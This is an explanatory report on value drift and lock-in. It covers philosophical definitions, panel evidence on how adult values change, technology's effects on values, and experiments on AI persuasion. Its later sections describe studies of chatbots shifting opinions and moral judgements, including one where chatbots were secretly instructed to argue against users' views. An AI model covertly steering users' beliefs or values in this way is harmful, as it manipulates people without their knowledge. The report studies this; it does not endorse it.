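# Value drift and lock-in: how advanced technology could change what people care about, and whether the change could be undone

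## What are value drift and value lock-in?

Value drift is change over time in what a person or a population cares about. Value lock-in is an event after which the values that steer the world have little chance of turning out any other way. Philosophers and AI researchers have worried about both for more than twenty years. The worry has grown because strong AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds the best human experts at nearly all mental work, might speed up drift and make lock-in possible.

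Miriam, an invented example, is forty and keeps the books for a few small firms. She cares about her family, doing honest work and her religion, and they take up most of her week. Ten years after strong AI arrives, she cares about none of them. She hasn't quarrelled with anyone, but when her children call, she sometimes doesn't answer. Machines keep the books, she stopped praying around the fourth year, and she spends her days on absorbing activities that she would struggle to explain to her younger self. She is content and doesn't want to go back.

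Neither her contentment nor the dismay she would have felt at forty can settle what, if anything, has gone wrong. She is judging her life by standards that have changed, and people have often dreaded changes that they later had good reason to welcome. Answering the question requires knowing what sort of thing changed in her and whether it could still change back.

### Values and preferences

In this report, a value is something a person cares about for its own sake and not only as a means. A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, which is roughly how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines it. A preference may reveal little on its own. In the entry's example, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture.

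A person's preferences can change while their values stay the same. Decision theorists usually represent this by giving each outcome a number, its utility, for how much the person wants it. They then multiply each utility by the outcome's probability and add the results. Suppose Miriam, at forty, works Saturdays to pay for her son's medical training. The money raises his chance of qualifying by 60 percentage points, his qualifying has a utility of 20 for her, and losing her Saturdays has a utility of −5. Working scores 0.6 × 20 − 5 = 7, against 0 for staying at home, so she works. Then tuition becomes nearly free, and she learns that her money now adds only 10 percentage points. Working now scores 0.1 × 20 − 5 = −3, so she stops, though she values her son's qualifying and her Saturdays as much as before.

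Suppose instead that tuition costs the same as before, but she now cares less about her son's hopes, so his qualifying is worth only 5 to her. The sum is 0.6 × 5 − 5 = −2, and again she stops working Saturdays. This time her values changed rather than her beliefs, but an onlooker would see the same behaviour.

In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, used broccoli as an example to distinguish means from ends. In Frank Lantz's paraphrase in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Grace likes broccoli and would not mind coming to like some other food, but would mind losing the underlying value of having food to enjoy. When Hanson asked for a specific change worth fearing, Grace suggested AIs that just want to make a profit, and Hanson replied that people already want that.

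Some people conclude from the distinction between means and ends that a rational person keeps her ends as they are unless she values the change itself. On this view, new facts can show her better ways to pursue her ends, but they can't show that the ends are mistaken. For example, a mother who could choose to become indifferent to her children has good reason to refuse, because she would then look after them less. People who believe in moral facts would reply that ends can be mistaken and that learning could correct them.

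Both sides assume that a person has a fairly clear list of goals, which may not be true. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman discuss this problem in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a long study of whether AI could make institutions last almost indefinitely. A machine could conceivably store its goals as an explicit formula, separate from the rest of its thinking, and learn any number of facts without its goals changing. Human values, on their account, seem to be spread across many rules of thumb, gut feelings and habits of thinking. In a mind like that, a new experience can change what the person knows and what she wants at the same time.

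Miriam took up bookkeeping to pay the rent. By forty she was proud of it and would have done some of it for free, so a means had become an end, though she couldn't say when. The change in her religion is even harder to classify. If she stopped praying because she concluded that nobody was listening, that looks like a change of belief. But she had also loved the hymns and the people in the next pew, and she gave those up too. Even Miriam might not be able to say which part of the change came from new information.

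### Drift

Value drift is change in the values of a person or population over time, whether or not anyone chose the change or would approve of it. The entry on *value drift* at LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, applies the term to AI systems as well as people and describes the change as often unintended. This report uses the term more broadly, so a man who sets out to become less selfish and succeeds has drifted, and so has a country that comes to hate slavery. Whether people would endorse a given change is a separate question, and the answer depends on whether the test is, say, approval beforehand or approval after long reflection.

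A population's values can drift without anyone changing their mind. Suppose nine people in ten care about music and play for their own sake, one in ten cares only about output, and children share their parents' values. If the output-minded group doubles relative to everyone else each generation, it will outnumber them by 16 to 9 after four generations. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) described a world where this kind of change continues until only work is left. He also pointed out that it could happen faster than human generations allow, because minds running on computers could copy themselves and might double in number in days.

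### Lock-in

Drift by itself can be reversed. Miriam's children might change her mind, and her grandchildren might take up religion again. After lock-in, the world as a whole would be very unlikely to return to its earlier values.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in as an event that greatly reduces uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run, leaving far fewer possibilities with more than a trivial chance. Human extinction would qualify. So would separate groups rushing into space, if that made worldwide coordination permanently impossible. Finnveden and colleagues are most concerned with global value lock-in. Before it, powerful actors might end up with any of many different values. Afterward, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. A lock-in can eventually end and still count, provided it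 lasts at least millions of years and makes a real difference to how good the future is.

The uncertainty here is that of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like this one and still treats the weather, or the DNA of people not yet born, as chance. Calling a regime "50% likely to be very stable" then means there are even odds that such an observer would expect the regime to last.

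Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) had described lock-in differently, as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation are almost impossible to change. That description leaves open for whom change is almost impossible. For example, AI guardians built to dislike amending a charter would be able to amend it but never would. Finnveden and his co-authors avoid this problem by asking only what is likely. They acknowledge the drawback that their definition doesn't distinguish a rash decision to freeze one person's best guess from the settled view of a society that has reflected for a very long time and would still listen to a new argument.

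The definition also covers only powerful actors. Miriam could stay indifferent to her family for the rest of her life without any global lock-in. The world's values could lock in even if she and billions of others kept changing their minds, as long as those changes didn't affect the outcome.

The philosopher William MacAskill calls this the best definition available in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), but finds the term awkward. "Lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave, yet in some of the cases MacAskill most wants to capture, the people in charge could change society whenever they liked and keep choosing not to. Defining lock-in as a state that persists isn't enough either, because a test for persistence that is too loose includes cases nobody has in mind, and one that is too strict excludes a society stuck forever in a cycle of boom and bust. An event can also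 matter permanently without fixing a society in one state. If the United States or China came to dominate the world after building superintelligent AI, its system of government might change dramatically over time, but which of the two had won could still make a lasting difference.

MacAskill therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". An effect has this property if it could easily have gone otherwise, will last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole span, and predictably alters how good the future is. Lock-in is a high degree of persistent path-dependence, with no sharp threshold, since nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty is "notable". The predictability condition excludes many effects. For example, a forgotten Bronze Age quarrel may have shaped everything since, but it doesn't count if even a well-informed observer couldn't have said whether it would make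 the future better or worse.

### Why the two dangers can follow one another

Whether values changing too easily (drift) looks worse than values becoming too hard to change (lock-in) depends a good deal on how highly one rates present values. Someone who thinks people today are right about the main things stands to lose a lot from drift, and may want to make a few things permanent, such as basic human rights, an example Finnveden and colleagues mention. Someone struck by how sure people in earlier centuries were that slavery was acceptable will want to keep values open to change.

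The remedies also interfere with each other. A sufficiently cautious institution could prevent drift by forbidding any reasoning that might cause it, but in the extreme case this would end progress in philosophy. Bostrom considered a society that bans individual experiment and social reorganisation for much the same purpose, and judged such a "fossilized world" undesirable in itself. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest a middle ground, in which an institution might resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection.

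Drift can also come before lock-in. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is wildly unpredictable while it spins but always leaves the ball in one slot, not necessarily a good one. Suppose that in the eleventh year Miriam's contented country adopts a charter for AI systems to enforce. By then hardly anyone cares about churches or family life, so hardly anyone speaks up for them, and the charter leaves them out. If the country had voted in the second year, it would have locked in quite different values, and there is no special reason to think either date was the right one.

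There is a simple argument that some settling of this kind must eventually happen. If every year carries a fixed chance *p* of entering a state that society never leaves, the chance of having entered one after *n* years is $1-(1-p)^n$. If *p* were one in a thousand, a figure invented for illustration, that chance would be 63% after a thousand years and more than 99% after five thousand. But the yearly chance may not be fixed, and if it falls fast enough, the total might never get near 100%. Finnveden and colleagues reply that if stable states that now look fairly likely became permanently very unlikely, something must already have stabilised. That seems right, but what stabilised might not be anyone's values.

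### Strong AI and the speed of the transition

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. "Strong AI" is a slightly different standard, which requires AI to match the best experts, but only at mental work and regardless of cost. Neither term requires a machine far beyond human ability.

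As of December 2026, the leading AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has helped solve some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The models do less well on tasks whose results are hard to check, such as inventing new research methods or judging other people's research, so strong AI does not exist yet.

The transition is the passage from today's AI to strong AI and its effects. A slow one takes decades, and a fast one takes a few years or less. MacAskill thinks it is at least reasonably likely that AGI will arrive within the lifetimes of people alive today and set off explosive technological development. Society would then go through many of the relevant inventions in "just years or decades", which covers both speeds. A slow transition would last the rest of Miriam's working life and a good part of her children's, while a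 fast one could end before a child now starting secondary school finishes.

### Where the two worries came from

Bostrom's 2002 essay *Existential Risks* describes both among humanity's possible failures: a slow erosion of its core values by evolution, and a stable, intolerant world government founded on mistaken religious or ethical convictions. Bostrom developed the erosion worry in the 2004 essay on human evolution, concluding that if evolution was heading that way by default, only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-maker at the top, could stop it. A year later, in *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) warned that surveillance and mind control might make such an order perpetually stable, so the proposed remedy for drift could itself lead to lock-in. Ord and MacAskill discussed the subject in books in 2020 and 2022, and the two Forethought studies followed in 2023 and August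 2025. In September 2025, Hanson (2025) wrote *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book on superhuman AI argues, in Hanson's paraphrase, that the way a mind evolved or was trained tells you little about what it will want in new conditions. Hanson asks in the title whether any change at all would then be fatal. Most of this work was argument. Experiments on values came in 2026 and covered minutes and days, whereas Miriam's case takes ten years. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), short talks with a persuasive chatbot shifted people's moral judgements, and the shift persisted after 14 days. That July, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind modelled a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Their paper, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, found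 that assistants tied too firmly to their users' past values could keep those values from adapting, even without a tyrant. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), published in September, a chat of at most ten minutes that named no values and pushed in no direction still temporarily moved people's reported priorities towards personal concerns, by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points more than a non-interactive AI control did.

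## How much do people's values change, and what changes them?

Whether the change in Miriam's values over ten years counts as radical depends on how much people's values shift in an ordinary decade. After about forty, most people's values shift only a little, and much of the change that surveys record is probably noise. But whole populations have changed their minds on particular questions within twenty years.

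### The same adults, years apart

Many psychologists who measure values use Shalom Schwartz's scheme, which arranges ten types of value, such as benevolence, security, power and hedonism, in a circle. Neighbouring types tend to go together, and opposite types tend to conflict. Conservation (tradition, conformity and security) is opposite openness to change, and self-enhancement (power and achievement) is opposite self-transcendence (care for people close to us and for the world at large).

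Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, from 2008 to 2020. In seven surveys, participants answered questions on 36 items, such as "an exciting life" and "family security", which the researchers converted into scores on nine of Schwartz's value types. For each value, they compared how people ranked relative to one another at different dates. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone had kept the same rank, and 0 that the first ranking did not predict the second. The average was 0.53 between neighbouring surveys, one to three years apart, and 0.44 over the full twelve years.

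Those correlations are probably low because the questionnaire is imprecise, and people's answers vary from one sitting to the next whatever the gap. The average was already about 0.54 when two surveys were only a year apart, and it fell only to 0.44 over twelve years. People are unlikely to change their deepest commitments substantially within a year and then barely change them over the next eleven. If the imprecision shrinks every correlation by the same factor, dividing 0.44 by 0.54 gives a rough estimate of the underlying stability over twelve years, about 0.8. This estimate is a little high, because it treats any real change in the first year as noise.

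Correlations of this kind also miss changes that everyone shares. If everybody came to care more about security by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same and the correlation would be perfect. So Leijen and colleagues also tracked averages. Among Millennials, who were about 21 when the study began, benevolence, universalism, self-direction and security gained importance, while stimulation and power lost it. Older generations changed less, and the oldest hardly at all. However, the sample had only 106 Millennials, and the researchers kept only the 24% of the original panel who had answered every time. People whose lives changed greatly in those years, for better or worse, may have been more likely to drop out.

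Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, examined two longer German panels, one of 1,209 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers over 18 years and one of 19,566 members of the general population over 26 years. They found that all the values they studied kept changing up to the age of 40, though more slowly than in youth. Self-transcendence and conservation rose with age, and self-enhancement fell. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* used 11 years of data on 10,860 people and found that values kept changing into late adulthood, with few differences between people born at different times. This does not fit well with the simpler Dutch result above, so 40 is at best a rough marker of when values settle.

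In these averages, people come to care more about others and about order and tradition as they age. Miriam's values mostly change in the opposite direction. She also loses three of her central concerns at once, which is unlike anything in the averages.

### Telling change from noise

Asking someone the same question twice can't show whether she changed her mind or ticked the wrong box, but asking a third time helps. If she answers yes and then, two years later, no, her next answer should be no again if she really changed her mind. If the no was a slip or a passing mood, her next answer is about as likely to be yes as no.

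Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, built a statistical test on this idea and applied it to 183 items from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. The items cover attitudes and habits as well as values, and each person was interviewed three times over four years. The test distinguishes what Kiley and Vaisey call "active updating", in which new experiences permanently move a person's baseline, from "settled dispositions", in which people drift away from a baseline and come back.

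One question was whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 gave a different answer the second time, and 147 of those stuck with the new answer the third time. Pure noise would have produced about 129, so Kiley and Vaisey put the number of lasting changes at about 18, less than 1% of the sample. That subtraction seems to come out too low by half. If *P* people really changed, only the other 257 − *P* were answering at random, and half of those would repeat the new answer by luck:

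$$P + \frac{257-P}{2} = 147, \quad \text{so } P = 37.$$

That is only 1.6% of the sample, and the question was one of the less settled ones. Kiley and Vaisey found no sign of lasting change on 40% of the items, and on most of the rest they estimated that under 1% of people had made a lasting change.

Even a low rate of lasting change adds up over a lifetime. If 1.6% of people changed their minds for good every two years, and changing once didn't affect the chance of changing again, about 28% would have done so at least once in forty years. This may partly explain why researchers with longer-running data seem to put less emphasis on stability. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which drew on six long-running panels, found that lasting change among adults is real, though small compared with the stable differences between them. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based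 Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, had extended the test to more than 500 questions and found stronger support for settled dispositions. A later paper, *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, argued that both camps should have asked how much people change, rather than whether they do. It found that change within people was common but generally small across 609 items from seven surveys in five countries.

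Changes were most likely to last when something outside the person reinforced them. Changes in party membership, for example, persisted more than changes in political ideology. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that a person who starts going to church makes friends there who keep her attending. The same mechanism would make Miriam less likely to return once she had left, since she would no longer see the people at church who might have drawn her back.

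People's moral judgements can change within two weeks. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life a transplant would add and how much they used to drink. Each session had 60 choices. Six of them appeared twice in every session, with the order shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. The 404 people who completed at least three valid sessions changed their answer to the same case 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the case.

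People changed their choices more often on cases they found hard, as one would expect even if their values were stable, because someone who rates two patients almost equally could easily choose either. But this kind of noise may not explain everything. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session and found that two models of the same person agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (a correlation of −0.12). Many of the steadier participants also came to rely more heavily on whichever feature mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they really thought, or they may equally have been getting bored and looking for a short cut. Their choices would look the same in both cases, and the researchers concluded that one can't tell which is happening in an individual without asking for reasons.

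This makes value drift hard to detect early. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever someone's moral answers changed would go off constantly, even over two ordinary weeks, and waiting to see whether a change persisted would take years.

### Do people see it coming?

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, reported that people of all ages believe they have changed a lot but will stay roughly as they are now. They surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some recalled how much their personality, values or tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much theirs would change over the next ten. In every decade of life, people remembered more change than they predicted. In a smaller test with 170 adults, one group said what they would pay to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, and another said what they would pay today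 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier. The first group's price was 61% higher.

If this is right, Miriam at forty would have been a poor judge of her own future even without AI. But the researchers never followed anyone over time. The psychology writer Christian Jarrett (2013) pointed out in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* that the larger change was the one people remembered, and their memories may be wrong. The team checked its personality results against a separate panel that had tracked real change, although with a different questionnaire, but it had no such check for values. If values after forty shift as little as the Dutch panel suggests, the people who predicted little change may have been more accurate than those who remembered a lot.

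The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a separate objection, which the journalist David Berreby reported. Suppose each of a person's five tastes has a 30% chance of changing in the next decade. The best guess about each one is that it will stay the same, yet the chance that at least one changes is $1-0.7^5$, or 83%. So a person can answer "no change" five times and also expect to change, without any illusion. The team also asked more than a thousand people about their overall change, and people again reported more change than others predicted. Ellenberg's objection doesn't apply to that question, but Jarrett's point about memory still does.

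Later studies that followed people over time have not settled whether people underestimate how much they will change. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used an American study with three waves of interviews about nine years apart. They compared how satisfied people at the second wave expected to be in ten years with how satisfied the same people said they were at the third. Most people had been accurate or had expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) reanalysed the same data and concluded that people systematically expect too little. Life satisfaction is also not a value. The closest to firm support comes from *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, which concerns people's beliefs about other people's personalities. In that paper, 887 Americans judged that personality changes less over a lifetime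 than things like health do, but panel data on 166,971 people showed it changing about as much as many of those things.

### Changing a population without changing anyone's mind

In 1972 more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Thirty years later the view had become so rare that the General Social Survey dropped the question. This shift needs explaining if adults seldom change their minds for good.

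One way a population's values change is that new adults with different views replace older ones, which sociologists call cohort replacement. In an imaginary country where people enter adulthood at 18 and die at 78, with equal numbers at every age, one sixtieth of adults are replaced each year. At first, 20% of adults of every age approve of something. From then on, 80% of each new group of 18-year-olds approve, and nobody changes their mind. After ten years, a sixth of the adults are new and approval is 30%. It reaches 50% after thirty years and 80% after sixty. This process differs from output-minded people outbreeding music lovers because it can happen even if everyone has the same number of children, as long as the children grow up with different views from their parents.

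In the Dutch panel, younger generations cared more about hedonism than older ones, but no generation's attachment to it changed over the twelve years. If that pattern holds, the Netherlands will probably become more hedonistic as its oldest citizens die.

There is also a limit to how fast cohort replacement can change public opinion. In the imaginary country, approval rises each year by one sixtieth of the gap in approval between those entering adulthood and those leaving it. Even if every 18-year-old approved and every 78-year-old disapproved, approval would rise by only about 1.7 percentage points a year. Gallup, the polling company, found that support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose from 27% in 1996 to 60% in 2015. That rise of 33 points in nineteen years is slightly more than cohort replacement could produce even in this extreme case, so many people must have changed their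 minds.

In Kiley and Vaisey's test, all six items on gay rights showed lasting change within individuals between 2006 and 2014. During those years, Barack Obama and other leading Democrats endorsed same-sex marriage, and some leading Republicans followed. Kiley and Vaisey see this as support for an older theory that opinion changes when an issue is prominent and political leaders change their positions on it.

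They contrast it with legalising marijuana, where they say views changed mainly through cohort replacement. That is hard to believe. Gallup's figure for marijuana rose from 36% in 2005 to 51% in 2014, which is about as fast as cohort replacement could move it. Nearly every young person entering the adult population would have had to favour legalisation, and nearly every old person leaving it would have had to be against. Their conclusion probably reflects a limitation that Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge. Their model compares people with one another, so its constant term absorbs any change that moves everybody the same way. The panel evidence that adults' views are settled is therefore weakest for the kind of change that a technology reaching everyone at once might cause.

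### Technology as a cause

Inventions arrive together with roads, schools and money, so it is hard to show that an invention itself changed what people cared about. The best studies compare places that got the same invention at different times, for reasons that had little to do with local values.

One case is Brazil, where the network Rede Globo, which dominated the country's soap operas, spread from area to area over several decades. In 115 of its serials, 72% of leading female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had one, at a time when the average Brazilian woman was having several. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) used census data from 1970 to 1991 to compare areas before and after the signal reached them. Once it arrived, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year fell by about half a percentage point, or 5% of the average. Poorer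 women responded most. Parents in areas with the signal were also more likely to name babies after characters in that year's serials, which suggests that the stories themselves influenced them, and not only the time they spent watching television.

Brazil's fertility rate fell from 5.8 children per woman to 2.9 over those two decades, so soap operas explain only a small part of the decline. Having fewer children also doesn't prove that people's values changed. A woman may have always wanted time and money for other things, and learned from television that a respectable family could have only two children. In the terms used earlier, a change in her beliefs would then have changed her preference.

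Jensen and Oster (2009), in *The Power of TV*, came closer to measuring values. They interviewed women in 180 Indian villages each year from 2001 to 2003, during which time 21 of the villages got cable television. Women in those 21 villages became less likely to call wife-beating acceptable and less likely to want their next child to be a boy, and they reported more say in household decisions. Jensen and Oster estimate that 45 to 70% of the large initial gap in attitudes between villages and cities closed within two years of cable's arrival, far faster than any change in the Dutch or German panels. Some of this change may be women learning which answers sound modern to an interviewer, but fertility also fell, and births are harder to misreport than attitudes. The study covered at most two years after cable arrived, so it can't show whether the new attitudes lasted.

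Other effects have outlived their causes by centuries. In *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) tested the economist Ester Boserup's idea that because ploughing takes more upper-body strength than working with a hoe, men in plough societies took over the fields and women's work moved indoors. They found that in countries whose ancestors farmed with ploughs, women's participation in paid work is lower today by more than ten percentage points, after allowing for differences in income and many other factors. To test whether the plough caused the difference, they used the fact that soil and climate decide which crops will grow, and that some crops, such as wheat, reward ploughing while others, such as millet, don't. They also looked at children of immigrants in Europe and the United States, who share laws and labour markets but not ancestry. Daughters of families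 from plough societies were less likely to have jobs, which suggests that something was passed down at home.

That result is a little less certain than the two on television. Neighbouring countries resemble each other in many ways, and the economist Morgan Kelly showed in 2019 that this often makes studies linking the distant past to the present look more certain than they are. If the result holds, though, a tool can shape what people expect of women long after nearly everyone has stopped using it.

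### Has culture changed faster when economies grew faster?

Many people assume that growing wealth has changed people's values, and Robin Hanson has built a forecast for the age of AI on that link. There is decent evidence that richer societies hold different values. *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (Inglehart and Baker, 2000) compared 65 societies using surveys from 1981 to 1998. Those that had grown richer had generally become more tolerant and trusting and less attached to absolute rules. Where the economy collapsed, as in much of the former Soviet bloc, values moved in the opposite direction. Religious heritage continued to matter, and historically Protestant and historically Catholic countries still differed from each other even as both changed.

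Inglehart explains changes in values by cohort replacement. In his account, people form their values when young, under the conditions of the time, and mostly keep them, so a society's average values shift as younger generations replace older ones. When the economy grows rapidly, grandparents and grandchildren grow up in very different circumstances, so their values differ more and the average shifts faster.

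A correlation between wealth and values doesn't show which came first. Ruck, Bentley and Lawson (2018), in *Religious change preceded economic change in the 20th century*, found that countries tended to become less religious before they grew richer, and that tolerance predicted later growth even better than secularization did. No one ran surveys of values in 1920, so they used later answers from people born early in the century to estimate what their countries believed when those people were young. This works only if values form early and then stay stable, which the panel researchers disagree about.

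The timing of changes within countries also counts against a simple link between economic growth and values. American income per person grew by less than 1% a year between 2006 and 2014, a period that included the worst recession since the 1930s, yet opinion on same-sex marriage was changing about as fast then as opinion on any moral question ever has. Attitudes in Indian villages changed within two years of cable television arriving, too soon for economic growth to have had much effect. A safer reading is that new circumstances and new things to watch and hear change values, and that growth often brings both.

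Even if Inglehart is right about how growth changes values, his mechanism would be too slow for a fast transition to strong AI. Generations take sixty years to turn over, however fast the economy grows. If the economy changed as much in five years as it did in the whole of the last century, only about a twelfth of adults would have come of age during that time, and any large shift in values would have to come from people like Miriam changing their minds in middle age.

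## How far can talking with AI change what a person values?

Soap operas showed every viewer in Brazil the same small families, whereas an AI assistant can respond to each user's own doubts, at any hour, for years. If anything changes the values of many middle-aged people quickly, talking with AI is an obvious candidate.

Talking with an AI would change a person's values in several steps. Suppose Miriam starts by asking an assistant about tax rules. The answers are good, so she asks more often and comes to trust it. Then she asks about her own life, such as whether to skip church when she's tired, or whether her son is being unfair to her. The assistant gives her arguments that suit her, or just keeps her company. She changes an opinion and perhaps, after enough of these changes, she cares about different things. There is good evidence for the steps up to the changed opinion, although researchers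 have mostly tested them separately, and most of the change in opinion fades within months. The evidence does not extend to the last step, from opinions to values.

The early steps towards such a change are common. In a survey of 2,028 British adults reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 33% said they had turned to AI for company, conversation or emotional support during the previous year, mostly through general-purpose chatbots. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days. Those whose model had information about them came to seek advice and share information differently from the rest.

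In *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) suggest how talking with AI could lead to gradual drift. People ask questions that reflect what they already think, the assistant tends to agree, and they become more confident without having learned anything. Their next questions are then narrower. This is plausible, but it is a proposal for research, not yet a finding.

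### Changing opinions

The first experiments dealt with beliefs and opinions. Jakesch and colleagues found in 2023 that when a model built to favour one side of a public debate helped people write about it, their text leaned towards that side, and so did their opinions afterwards. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that talking with a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Salvi and colleagues found evidence in 2025 that GPT-4 could out-argue human opponents when it had personal information about the person it was talking to.

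Much larger studies have since confirmed that AI is persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and rated it again. Untrained human persuaders moved them 4.7 points further than a chat on a neutral topic did. By the same measure, elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points and AI moved them about 13. The debaters did not become significantly better after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them.

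The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Whether the claims were true made little difference, and people mostly couldn't tell.

If this is how AI persuades, values may be harder to move than opinions. Facts can change what someone expects a policy to do, but it's less clear how they would make Miriam stop caring about her children. Even the AI's success at raising money fits this pattern. Its instructions were to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, and it persuaded people to give Save the Children 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus, on average, than professional fundraisers did. Most of the donors presumably cared about children already, and their preferences changed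 because their beliefs did.

A changed opinion is also a poor predictor of what people will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a persuasive conversation made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition, but the effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated.

### How much lasts, and how much happens in daily life

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42% of the effect of a conversation remained a month later. In a longer follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

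These figures suggest that a small part of the change may last. If 40% of an effect survived each month, only about 0.01% would remain after ten months ($0.4^{10}$), but Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 14% remained after a median of ten months. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and questions. Kiley and Vaisey found a similar pattern without any AI, in which most people who move away from their usual opinion return to it and a few settle on a new one.

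People in these studies were paid to have a persuasive conversation, which they would rarely do otherwise. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to daily life. The researchers gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use for their own purposes and paid them to have at least ten conversations a week. After a month, some people's chatbots began arguing against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic came up naturally. Eight weeks later, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

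The main problem for the hidden persuader was that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4% of conversations, and four people in ten never encountered it, even after the researchers added prompts to talk about economics. But this doesn't explain everything. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on a person who heard it because of them was about

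$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07 \text{ standard deviations,}$$

or a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as others but were no more persuaded. Some users also seem to have noticed. On average, they rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it.

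This is the best evidence that ordinary use of AI changes people's opinions very little, at least over a couple of months. It may be weaker evidence about values. Basic income is a narrow topic, and the chatbot could bring it up only in passing, at most once in a conversation. A chatbot's slight tendency to put personal success ahead of family duties could affect nearly all the advice Miriam asks for. Velez and colleagues point out that outside auditors could detect a broad political slant more easily than a hidden campaign on one issue, and the same is probably true of a slant in values. But a company might not have intended the slant and might not be looking for it.

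### Moral judgements and values

People's views on whether the moon landing happened are beliefs, while their views on whether the government should pay everyone a basic income depend on both beliefs about its effects and values such as fairness and self-reliance. Moral judgements are a little closer to values, and several experiments have shown that AI can change them.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, mentioned earlier for its two-week follow-up, was a small study of 53 young adults in Hong Kong. They used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. The average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when the chatbot argued for a stricter view, and fell from 7.5 to 7.1 when it argued for leniency.

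The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the second time anyway, so we would expect some of this movement even without persuasion. The researchers report that further checks ruled this out as the explanation. However, people's views on punishment changed much less consistently, and all the ratings were of the same few scenarios. Someone who becomes more forgiving of one manager may still care about fairness as much as before.

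Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested whether talking with a chatbot could change people's general approach to moral questions. They had 124 people judge 20 moral dilemmas and, a week later, discuss each one with a chatbot. One version of the chatbot followed strict moral rules, and the other was utilitarian, meaning it judged acts by their effect on everyone's well-being. The researchers then estimated how strongly each person leaned towards each way of thinking. After the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in attachment to rules and 0.98 in utilitarian leanings. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

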